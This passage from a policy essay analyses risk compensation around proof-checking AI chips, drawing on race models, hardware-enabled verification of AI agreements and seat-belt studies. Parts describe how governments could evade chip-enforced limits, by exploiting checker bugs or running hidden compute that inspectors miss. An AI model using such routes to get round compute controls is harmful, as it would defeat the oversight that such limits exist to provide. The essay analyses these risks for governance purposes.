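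A cap on total risk would be harder to get around. Gan models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and more capable AI, and compares rules that fix these shares with a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe. In his scenario, fixed shares lengthen the development of AI that outperforms top experts from 18 months to 30, whether or not safety research achieves anything. If it achieves nothing, the delay raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems stay in use longer. Under the risk cap, the delay depends on how productive safety research is. It is 25 months if the research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The scenario rests on one forecasting group's judgements, so these figures show only how the rules differ.

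A developer under such a ceiling cannot respond to added safety by taking more total risk than the ceiling permits. Gan assigns the measurement of that risk to outside assessors. If the assessors take a proof at face value, they will share the developer's false assurance and allow more risk than the ceiling was meant to permit.

Trammell also recommends safety work that protects modest systems more than very capable ones. Suppose the improvement from S = 2 to S = 4 applies only to the first unit of capability, and every further unit is as dangerous as before. The developer then has no reason to go beyond C = 1, and survival rises to 0.78 without any legal cap. This somewhat favours proof-checking hardware, because proofs work best for narrow programs in well-understood surroundings and can establish little about the most capable general systems. But if the developer wrongly believes the improvement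 covers every unit, it chooses C = 3 and survival falls to 0.29.

### A break-even test

A regulator who has no idea what k is can still use a simpler calculation, offered here only as an illustration. Let r be the share of harm that a safeguard removes from each unit of exposure. If exposure grows by a proportion g, total harm is (1 + g) × (1 − r) times what it was before. It falls only as long as

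g < r/(1 − r)

| Share of harm removed per unit of exposure | Growth in exposure that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent (2 times the original) |
| 80 per cent | 400 per cent (5 times) |
| 90 per cent | 900 per cent (10 times) |
| 99 per cent | 9,900 per cent (100 times) |

A very effective safeguard is therefore hard to cancel out if people know how effective it is. Suppose a developer believes the safeguard removes 90 per cent of the harm when it actually removes 50 per cent. If the developer expands until the risk seems the same as before, it multiplies exposure by ten. True harm is then 10 × 0.5, or five times what it was without the safeguard.

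Proofs are prone to this problem because the figures they give can be so small. The water company would conclude from its proof that the chip had cut the risk of a poisoning by a factor of 100,000, when the true factor was 100. If it expanded until the perceived risk returned to its old level, it would cause 1,000 times as much harm as before, although in practice it would have too few treatment plants to expand that far.

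The test assumes that harm grows in proportion to exposure, which is reasonable for independent accidents at separate plants. This assumption understates the harm if a single bug in the checker could affect every plant at once, or if the developer also moves to more powerful systems, which do more damage when they fail. In those cases a smaller expansion would cancel the gain.

### How far to trust the model

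Trammell's result depends heavily on the assumption that benefits have no upper limit, so the developer can always gain more by accepting more risk. He considers that assumption unrealistic and shows what happens when there is a limit. If C cannot usefully exceed 3 and k = 1, survival falls to 0.47 as S rises to 4, as before. Beyond that point the developer gains nothing by raising C, so survival climbs to 0.69 at S = 8 and 0.90 at S = 30.

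Aviation appears to have followed this path. Early safety improvements led more people to fly and so increased the total number of crashes, but later ones made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Trammell's example of the opposite is heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, apparently because its dangers put most people off. He expects that if it were made as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular and kill more people. He suspects the same reasoning explains why compensation seems stronger in motor racing than in ordinary driving.

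The size of the effect also depends on the curve that links capability to survival, so a regulator can rely on the model for the direction of the effect but not its size. Trammell tries P = 1 − C²/S as an alternative. With k = 0, survival is again the same at every S, at two-thirds. With k = 1, it falls from 0.85 to 0.81 as S rises from 2 to 4, a much smaller drop than the one from 0.61 to 0.47 under the original curve. Another of his alternatives, P = S/(C + S), is more extreme than he acknowledges. Whenever S is larger than k, the developer's expected benefit keeps rising with C, so without a cap the developer would keep raising C indefinitely.

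A reader of Trammell's essay raised a different objection. Developers can relax only if they are holding back, and the reader doubted that they were. If a company is already building the most powerful system it can and deploying it to everyone who will pay, it cannot respond to better safety by doing more, so none of the safety gain is lost. Trammell largely agreed that AI companies were not holding back at the time, but he expected restraint to matter more once systems promised enormous benefits and also posed large risks.

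There are some signs of that change. Gan reports that in 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that slowing the growth of capabilities could give safety researchers and testers another year or two. Arguing for restraint doesn't show that a company is practising it. If the objection is right, a hardware guarantee would change the behaviour of cautious companies most, because they have precautions to relax. A company that ignores safety would carry on as before, with somewhat better protection.

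The same reader thought that much technical safety research is useful because it helps people agree on how large the risks are. If developers do hold back, the greatest danger might come from the one that most underestimates the risk. Proof-checking hardware could help developers agree on the risk if it published what each proof assumes and leaves out. If it published only a pass or fail, everyone would see the same result but couldn't tell how much risk remained.

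Time is another complication, since Trammell's developer adjusts at once and real ones take a while. Return to the 100 treatment plants that have two accidents a year between them. A chip halves the risk at each plant, and water companies respond by adding AI dosing at 50 more plants every year:

| Year | Plants with the chip | Accidents with the chip | Accidents at the original 100 plants without it |
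|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 250 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 300 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 |

An inspector who stopped counting after two years would correctly credit the chip with preventing 1.5 accidents in that time, but the gain is gone by the end of the fifth year. Trammell gives the lag as one reason why studies usually find that safety measures help, and as a reason to be careful with such findings. The safer years are still worth having, especially if people use them to improve the next safeguard.

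He advises looking for safety work with a long lag before anyone can take advantage of it. Proof-checking chips may not qualify, because developers would know about the mandate years before the hardware was ready. They could plan larger systems in the meantime and deploy them as soon as the chips arrived.

Trammell also leaves out the developer's own safety work, to keep crowding out separate from risk compensation. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how much this omission can matter in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They model a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The law sets a minimum level of safety for one or both, and the two share the revenue from the finished product.

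A simplified version of their model shows the mechanism. Suppose each firm earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the amount it adds itself. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 and the product has a safety level of 1. Now suppose a law requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.9. The AI company can add nothing, because the specialist still profits from supplying the full 0.9. The AI company's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, the specialist's falls from 0.75 to 0.09, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9. A stricter minimum of 1.2 would have made the product safer.

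Laufer and colleagues find this effect in a wide range of cases. It requires only that, without the law, the AI company would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. Suitable minimums for both firms avoid the problem and can leave both better off. A proof-checking mandate could easily put the whole burden on the specialist. If the water company has to supply a proof for its dosing program, the firm whose AI wrote the program has less reason to make that AI reliable.

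Other reasonable assumptions lead to a milder result than Trammell's. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), developers choose how fast to advance towards a prize of fixed size. When safety research becomes more productive, competing companies lose 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain by going faster. A single decision-maker acting for all of them also speeds up when safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent. The fixed prize probably explains much of the difference from Trammell, because in Gan's model going faster brings the prize sooner without making it larger.

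### Who benefits from extra deployment and who pays for it

Lower survival does not necessarily mean that the developer has made a mistake. In the first example, raising S from 2 to 4 increased its expected benefit from 1.21 to 1.89, even though a catastrophe became more likely. It could have stayed at C = 1. A developer that understands the risks and bears all the consequences can never be worse off for having a better safeguard, since it can carry on as before. The same is true of a town that knowingly accepts the remaining risk of AI dosing in return for cleaner water.

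Taking other people's interests into account could justify either more or less deployment than a developer would choose. Customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it, so the developer may deploy too little of a useful and fairly harmless system. It is likely to deploy too much of a system that could cause a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it owns, while the damage may fall on millions of people who never used its product and had no say in the decision.

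Trammell's model can show the conflict if the public has its own value of k. Suppose that the public gains as much from each unit of capability as the developer does, but values life without risky AI at 10 instead of 1. The developer still makes the choice:

| Safety work, S | Capability the developer chooses, C | Probability of survival | Expected benefit to the developer | Expected benefit to the public |
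|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 7.7 | 11.2 |

The developer gains from every increase in safety work, but the public loses at first. The public is better off than it would be with no risky AI only once S passes about 17.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley problem". Even a selfish developer will not deploy a very badly aligned system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If the system is very well aligned, the developer deploys it and accidents are unlikely. Between these extremes, deployment is worthwhile for the developer but too dangerous for everyone else. Safety work that improves a badly aligned system only enough to reach this middle range makes the world more dangerous.

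The far side of the valley is safer in their account than in the table. In the table, the public comes out ahead at S = 20 despite a 61 per cent chance of catastrophe, but only because the benefits grow without limit. With C capped at 1, the public comes out ahead once S passes about 10.5, where the chance of survival is 91 per cent. The cap narrows the valley and ensures that its far side is safer.

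Guest and colleagues add that regulators, and anyone else who influences a decision to deploy, can also lead society into the valley. A company that does not realise how dangerous its system is can do the same. If a powerful system could do harm during training, the problem arises earlier, when the developer decides whether to start or continue training.

They do not conclude that people should stop working on alignment, and they expect that governments can manage the problem. They propose a licensing regime that lets a regulator block deployments riskier than society will accept. They also propose a "windfall clause", which obliges developers to share profits above some very high level and so leaves them less to gain from a risky deployment. Finally, they recommend tight security around the most dangerous models to keep reckless groups from stealing and deploying them.

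A proof-checking mandate is a licensing regime in which the chip enforces the licence. It could keep society out of the valley if the specification is strict enough. In the table, a standard that a system could meet at S = 2 would satisfy the developer, but a chip working correctly would then approve a deployment that leaves the public much worse off. The regulator has to base the standard on what the public stands to lose, and developers will have an incentive to argue for a lower one.

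Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a related argument that holds even if nobody becomes more reckless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher, so her fall will be worse. Likewise, if an AI system is bound to fail eventually and keeps growing more powerful, a safety measure that postpones the first failure will make that failure more destructive.

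Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Safety might improve faster than danger grows, people might find ways to limit the damage from a failure, or the benefits and lessons along the way might outweigh the harm. They doubt the first because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last.

Their conclusion follows if failure is certain and the system keeps growing more powerful until it happens. But a good enough safeguard may prevent failure altogether, and a legal cap on capability would stop that growth at a level where a failure would be survivable. A licence offers no such protection, because a flaw in the checker could go unnoticed for years while developers relied on it to run ever more powerful systems.

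## Predicting how rival developers and governments respond

The developer in Trammell's model can always choose not to offset a safety gain by taking more risk. A developer with rivals has less freedom, because another company or country may overtake it if it holds back. Competition can turn even a small safety improvement into a reason to rush. A mandate could instead reduce the pressure to rush if the chips let each side show the other that it is holding back.

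### A race between two states

The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to use a risky new technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. Each period, it also decides whether to use the technology and how powerful a version to use, up to its knowledge level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. For a state below level 3, the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but the highest chance of disaster. A version one level lower is safer because the state understands it better.

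An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If both states make an attempt, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and chance decides the order if the versions are equal. The race continues if nobody wins and there is no disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. The number e, between 0 and 1, stands for *enmity*, or how much each state minds the other winning.

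A safety improvement makes each use of the technology less dangerous, but it may also tempt the states to use a version that they would otherwise have left alone. Suppose that both are at level 2 and e is 0.3. The cautious version wins 45 per cent of the time, causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. The powerful version fails harmlessly only 5 per cent of the time. Each state has a 25 per cent chance per period of mastering the technology. Stafford and colleagues use these values in one of their charts, and solving the game for this tied position gives the following results:

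| Risk of disaster each time a state uses the powerful version | Version that both states use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22 per cent | Cautious | 9 per cent |
| 20 per cent | Powerful | 21 per cent |
| 15 per cent | Powerful | 16 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Powerful | 11 per cent |
| 6 per cent | Powerful | 6 per cent |

When the powerful version's risk per use is above about 21 per cent, each state is content with the cautious version as long as the other is too. Below that, each would gain by being the first to use the powerful version. A safeguard that cuts the risk per use from 22 to 20 per cent therefore more than doubles the chance of disaster. The risk per use has to fall to about 8 per cent before the race is as safe as it was to begin with. Stafford and colleagues prove that a jump of this kind occurs whenever the cautious version is fairly safe and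 neither too weak nor too strong.

The result depends on what each rival expects the other to do. At 22 per cent, both states may also use the powerful version simply because each expects the other to, and the chance of disaster is then 23 per cent. In that case the same safeguard lowers the risk slightly. The table shows the safest behaviour that neither state would want to abandon alone, as do the results in Stafford and colleagues.

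Hostility also changes the result. If e is 0.6, both states use the powerful version until its risk per use reaches about 34 per cent. Cutting that risk from 22 to 20 per cent then lowers the chance of disaster from 23 to 21 per cent, because both states were already using the powerful version. A safety improvement is therefore more likely to raise the chance of disaster between moderate rivals than between bitter enemies, although greater hostility never makes the race safer.

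It also matters which version becomes safer. Suppose the powerful version's risk stays at 20 per cent, but a safeguard cuts the cautious version's risk from 5 to 1 per cent. Both states can now settle on the cautious version, and the chance of disaster falls from 21 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do more good by making a less powerful technology safer, so that states choose it instead. Trammell likewise advises favouring safety work that protects modest systems. Both recommendations carry the same danger if governments think that a proof also covers the most powerful systems.

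Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also built a related model of the trade-off between safety and performance, with Paolo Bova and Nicholas Emery-Xu. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell everyone, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before, which would be an offset of 100 per cent.

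### The danger of falling behind

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race is the most dangerous kind if enmity is moderate, or if the state that is behind has little hope of winning. But if a hostile state is behind and still has a fair chance, the risk falls when it catches up. While it is behind, it will use technology that it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. Once it has caught up, it can compete just as well with a version it understands better.

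In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also took their opponent's last move into account. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the result agrees with the model.

A mandate could give countries with weaker tools for writing proofs a stronger reason to use chips without the checker. Developers in a country with much better tools will pass the chip's checks sooner, so a rival that complies will fall behind.

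### What kind of safety helps rivals to hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time. People know how to handle AI up to a certain level of capability, the *safety threshold*, which rises steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is above the threshold. If both companies stay exactly at the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, there is no risk.

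A company's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant rate λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting cooperation is impossible because each company would rather race. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed in all circumstances no longer makes sense, and pacing is possible. Between the two values, the companies may race or pace, depending on what they expect from each other.

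For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so that the two values are 0.5 and 1. With λ = 1.2, the companies can pace and avoid all risk. If a new chip makes it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold and λ falls to 0.4, the companies stop pacing and race while exposed to that risk. If the chip instead helps people learn to handle AI faster and g rises to 0.9, the two values fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the companies could keep pacing even if λ were 0.4.

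Proof-checking hardware would make it easier for companies to wait if it helped researchers raise the level of capability they can handle safely. But it would weaken the reason to wait if companies regarded it as protection for systems that nobody yet knew how to handle.

A safety rule does not slow a race if it leaves companies free to choose their speed. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan applies his model of competing companies to the accord and finds that it would not slow them down, because each still gains as much from speeding up. In his scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety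 lowers that chance to 54 per cent. With a common limit on capability research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4 per cent.

A proof-checking mandate would therefore slow a race if it capped training, but not if it merely licensed any program with a proof.

### The case for enforcement

The strongest argument for hardware enforcement is that rivals often rush because they cannot see what the other side is doing. The American atomic bomb project began partly out of fear of a German one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. If chips could show each government that the other was keeping to a limit, neither would have to rush for fear of what the other might be doing.

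Fudenberg and Koh's results support this argument. They consider companies that see each other's progress only after a delay, when a rival releases an internal model. A longer delay lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough, so a chip that promptly reported large training runs could make cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail.

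Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, ask when an agreement backed by such hardware would hold. They imagine two blocs that have agreed to limit AI and give the existing balance of power, with the agreement in force, a value of 1. Winning an AI race has a value of U, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If one bloc secretly breaks the agreement, the other eventually finds out and a race begins. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise the cheat wins with probability q. Cheating does not pay as long as

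U × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U is at most 1.5 and p is at least 10 per cent. Cheating is then not worthwhile if q is below 74 per cent, which they round to 75. They think hardware could detect cheating quickly enough to keep q below that. Their main text mistakenly gives the condition on U as at least 1.5, as does the overview of the same project by Petrie and colleagues. The correct condition, given in the appendix, is at most 1.5, because a more valuable victory makes cheating more tempting.

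Aarne and Petrie's appendix says that the agreement is stable, whatever a cheat's chances, if the risk of catastrophe (p) exceeds 1/U, where U is the value of victory relative to the balance of power. But their inequality gives 1 − 1/U. If victory is worth four times as much as the balance of power, the risk must exceed 75 per cent, not 25, to deter all cheating.

The inequality also shows how risk compensation could undermine an agreement. Each cell below gives the chance of winning, q, at which cheating starts to pay:

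| Value of winning, U | Catastrophe risk in a race, p = 33 per cent | p = 10 per cent | p = 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Over 99 per cent | 74 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | 75 per cent | 56 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 3 | 50 per cent | 37 per cent | 34 per cent |

Fear of catastrophe helps hold the agreement together. If governments come to believe that safe chips have made an uncontrolled race nearly harmless, the limit on q in the first row falls from 74 to 67 per cent. The chips also lower q itself by exposing cheats sooner, so they strengthen the agreement if q falls by more than the limit does. False assurance about the chips would weaken the agreement just as much without making a race any safer.

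Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their main example falls from 74 to 68 per cent. The answer depends even more on U, which nobody knows how to measure. A government that valued victory at three times the balance of power would cheat in every case in the table, assuming the first to cheat is more likely than not to win.

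### Why automatic enforcement may be less stable

A proof-checking mandate would prevent chips from running forbidden programs. Aarne and Petrie think that agreements in which chips only report what they do would probably be more stable. Under such an agreement, a government that catches its rival cheating can respond at once, because its own chips can run the same programs.

If every chip enforces the rules and one government finds a bug in the checker, it can bypass the restrictions on its own chips while its rival's chips remain restricted. The rival may need a long time to find a way around them, which gives the cheating government a much higher chance of winning. The recent bugs in Lean's kernel make this a realistic worry, particularly if all countries use the same checker.

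Automatic enforcement does have an advantage if someone could do irreversible damage within hours of breaking the rules, before others could respond. It also makes a sudden collapse less likely, because governments cannot switch every chip to forbidden work on the day an agreement ends. Aarne and Petrie accept both points but doubt that anyone could act that decisively that quickly.

Even good verification may support an agreement only for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the leading country and a follower stop developing more capable AI but keep adding computing power, so a secret programme can catch up faster as the pause goes on. The follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. In Gan's main example, the agreement is no longer worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving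 those costs extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling them makes it impossible from the start. Cheap and reliable chips could therefore be very useful, though they would not by themselves sustain the five-year pause that some forecasters propose.

Gan also finds that a ceiling on monthly risk can backfire if only the leading country adopts it. In his scenario, the ceiling lowers the chance that the country's own AI causes a catastrophe but raises the worldwide risk. It slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at a dangerous stage. A national proof-checking mandate could have the same effect if proofs became hardest to supply for the most capable systems.

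Governments should also be careful about how much the chips reveal. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state decides how much performance to give up for safety. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut back on safety to win when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities lowers the overall risk unless even a small lead almost guarantees victory. In that case, it may be better for a chip to confirm only that a training run stayed below the limit, as the flexHEG design allows, without showing how close it came.

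### Wider deployment as a selling point

Some proponents of secure chips present greater exposure as a benefit of safety rather than an unwanted response to it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could require such hardware in countries they only partly trust, which could allow "wider deployments to less secure jurisdictions, opening up new markets". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators may have less need to keep chips out of unfriendly countries if they can monitor how people use them. Chip companies would then have more customers, and so a reason to adopt the mechanisms.

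This can be a good trade, since people in those countries would gain access to useful AI. But the new places may be more dangerous than the old ones, much as land behind a levee is more dangerous than land on a hill. Suppose that a company runs an AI model in 20 data centres at home, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing the model to thieves. That gives an average of 0.2 thefts a year. A secure chip cuts the chance by 80 per cent, and the government responds by allowing 20 more data centres abroad, where the chance would be 5 per cent without the chip:

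| Case | Average thefts per year |
|---|---|
| Home only, without the chip | 0.20 |
| Home only, with the chip | 0.04 |
| Home and abroad, with the chip | 0.24 |
| The same, but the chip cuts the chance of theft abroad by only 40 per cent | 0.64 |
| Home and abroad, with the chip at home only | 1.04 |

Doubling the number of data centres is enough to cancel the gain here. Under the break-even test for a single developer, the number could have grown to five times as many, but only if the new data centres were as safe as the existing ones. The chip may also be less effective abroad if attackers there can tamper with the enclosure undisturbed.

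The last row gives the best argument for the trade. If the foreign data centres would otherwise run similar models on unprotected chips from another supplier, selling them secure chips reduces the yearly average from 1.04 to 0.24. A government should therefore ask what buyers would do without the deal. It should also have tested the chip against attackers who own it, and be able to let the chip's licence expire if something goes wrong.

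Chip sales to a serious rival need a stricter test than other sales, because the extra computing power could reduce stability more than the chips' built-in safeguards improve it. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up with a leader that has halted development in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring the follower from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

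Offering access to technology can also persuade rivals to show restraint. In *IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. Under that treaty, countries with nuclear weapons promised to share civilian technology with countries that agreed not to seek such weapons. Offering AI chips on similar terms makes sense if the buyer agrees to give up something dangerous, not just to use a particular chip.

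### What governments might relax

The best-documented possible response is for governments to loosen export rules. In January 2025 the United States published its AI Diffusion Framework, which extended controls on chips and AI models but let approved companies run data centres in a middle tier of countries if they met security conditions. Petrie and colleagues describe one such condition, under which people would be able to access the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers that make them work) only through a narrow interface from 2026. The United States was therefore prepared to allow access in return for security, although it did not ask for proofs of safety. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, so this arrangement was never properly tested.

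O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments would need extremely high confidence in the hardware before withdrawing existing controls, and would probably keep several layers of protection. They think secure chips are more likely to stop controls from spreading to other countries than to end existing ones. Exposure would still be higher than if the controls had spread, but the increase would be harder to notice because no rule would change.

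Governments might also cut inspections. An early memo on the design, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), says that checks on the chip could remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspectors. Aarne and Petrie are more cautious and expect that some inspections would still be needed to catch tampering. But they suggest that a mature system of automatic rules might make it acceptable to leave most AI computing largely untracked and uninspected.

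Governments would be making a mistake if they cut back the search for hidden computers because of proof-checking chips, since a chip cannot report on hardware that it is not part of. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides enforcement into keeping controlled chips under control, stopping people from acquiring others, and finding hidden capacity. As violations come to need less computing power, finding hidden capacity is the first of these to become impractical. Inspectors can find a large data centre but may miss a single rack. Better chips would let governments spend less on checking declared sites and use the savings to look for undeclared ones.

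Stafford and colleagues note that major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons for fear of killing civilians or starting a war by accident, and that partial safety improvements might persuade them to deploy such weapons. President Eisenhower accepted a similar risk when he authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, knowing that this made an accidental war more likely. A proof that a drone's software obeys its targeting rules could encourage a defence ministry to remove the human operator, even if the proof did not cover faulty intelligence or the enemy's reaction. This is conjecture, since no army has had such a proof to rely on.

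A ministry may also argue that it cannot wait while its rivals go ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption behind this argument, that racing without safety measures makes a country more secure. The race models support part of that criticism, because in them a country can improve its chance of winning and still be worse off if both sides become more likely to suffer a disaster.

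Weaker liability is also conjecture. Lawmakers might decide that a developer with a valid proof has taken reasonable care and should not have to pay for accidents. If the water company's program then poisoned people because of a mistake in the world model, the victims would bear the loss. The company would also have less reason to look for such mistakes, which is moral hazard in addition to any risk compensation.

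A finance ministry might treat the chips as a reason to spend less on other safeguards, such as testing AI systems, protecting whistleblowers or preparing for accidents. Proof-checking hardware does not yet exist, so there is no documented case of this. Petrie and colleagues instead advise using the chips alongside inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work, because those methods can reveal what people intend to do with a computation.

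## Evidence from drivers, racers and cyclists

The models of developers and rivals show why people might take more risk behind a safeguard, but not how much of its benefit that extra risk cancels in practice. Economists and psychologists have spent half a century trying to measure this on the roads, where millions of drivers received seat belts, better brakes and airbags, and crashes are common enough to analyze statistically.

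The offset is the share of the expected safety gain lost to riskier behaviour. Researchers have reported full, partial and zero offsets, and they mostly disagree about whether drivers changed their behaviour or something else changed at the same time.

### Peltzman's result and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s the United States required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether these rules had saved lives. He was most confident in his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

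According to a summary of the study on the economics site Econlib, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were more likely to survive a crash. That would be a full offset, with added deaths outside cars cancelling out the lives saved inside them. Peltzman (1975) was more cautious in a longer work, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, and described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

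Peltzman used economic and other trends to predict how many people would have died without the rules, then compared the prediction with the actual deaths. This method works only if the prediction is good. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* argued that he had chosen some of his variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. The critics rebuilt his equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. Peltzman's comparisons between places also disagreed with his results over time.

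Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of an offset. But in the 1990s Garbacz published several studies of seat belts that seemed to support Peltzman. Since the same researcher got both results, the method is probably too sensitive to the choice of data. National death totals also reflect other changes on the roads. If more people had taken up motorcycling, motorcyclists' deaths would have risen even if car drivers had behaved exactly as before.

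### What happened when states required seat belts

Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because American states passed them at different times. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compares belt use and deaths in each state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and separates the deaths of people in cars from those of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's seat belt doesn't protect cyclists, so it can affect their deaths only by changing how the driver behaves.

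The answer depended on what they compared. The figures give the percentage change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 1 per cent:

| Comparison | People in cars | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring lasting differences between states | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Comparing each state with itself over time | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| The same, but using only changes in belt use that the laws caused | −0.13 | −0.04 |

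The first row links seat belts to more deaths, including among people who wear them, probably because people buckle up more in states with dangerous roads. Comparing each state with itself over time removes that problem. The third row also allows for the possibility that a bad year on the roads frightens people into wearing belts. Belts then clearly protect people in cars, and Cohen and Einav find no clear effect on anyone else. They conclude that earlier researchers, including Garbacz, mistook the effect of dangerous roads for the effect of belts.

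The true value of the last figure in the table could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.28 and +0.20. In another version of the calculation, the extra deaths outside cars equal about 13 per cent of the lives saved inside them, but the true share could be zero or as high as 40 per cent. Cohen and Einav also found, in one version of their analysis but not in another, that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a rise of about 8 per cent in deaths outside cars. They cannot explain this result. On this study's evidence, a full offset is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

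It would also miss drivers who endanger only themselves, for example by taking an empty bend too fast. A rough calculation suggests how large that effect could be. Laboratory studies suggest that a belt prevents about 45 per cent of deaths among front-seat occupants in crashes. About 35,000 people a year died in cars during the period. If half of all occupants wore belts and everyone was equally likely to crash, one more percentage point of belt use should have saved about 200 lives a year. Cohen and Einav's two main estimates are about 90 and 136. If changes in driving explained the whole shortfall, they would have offset between a third and a little over half of the expected saving.

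Some of the shortfall probably has another cause. Careful drivers are more likely to wear belts, and they have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that crash tests and police reports exaggerate the benefits of seat belts because they miss both this difference between drivers and any change in how belted drivers behave. A crash test has no driver who might speed up, and police reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash. Worse performance on the road than in the laboratory therefore doesn't show on its own that a safeguard made people reckless.

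In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws with strong enforcement cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9 per cent, and the main results again showed no increase in deaths among people outside cars. A few alternative calculations found an increase, including most of those giving more weight to populous states. The benefit also seemed to grow with time. In one analysis, deaths in cars were 5 per cent lower in the year a strong law took effect and nearly 9 per cent lower after four or more years. If drivers had gradually begun to take more risks because they were protected, the benefit should have shrunk.

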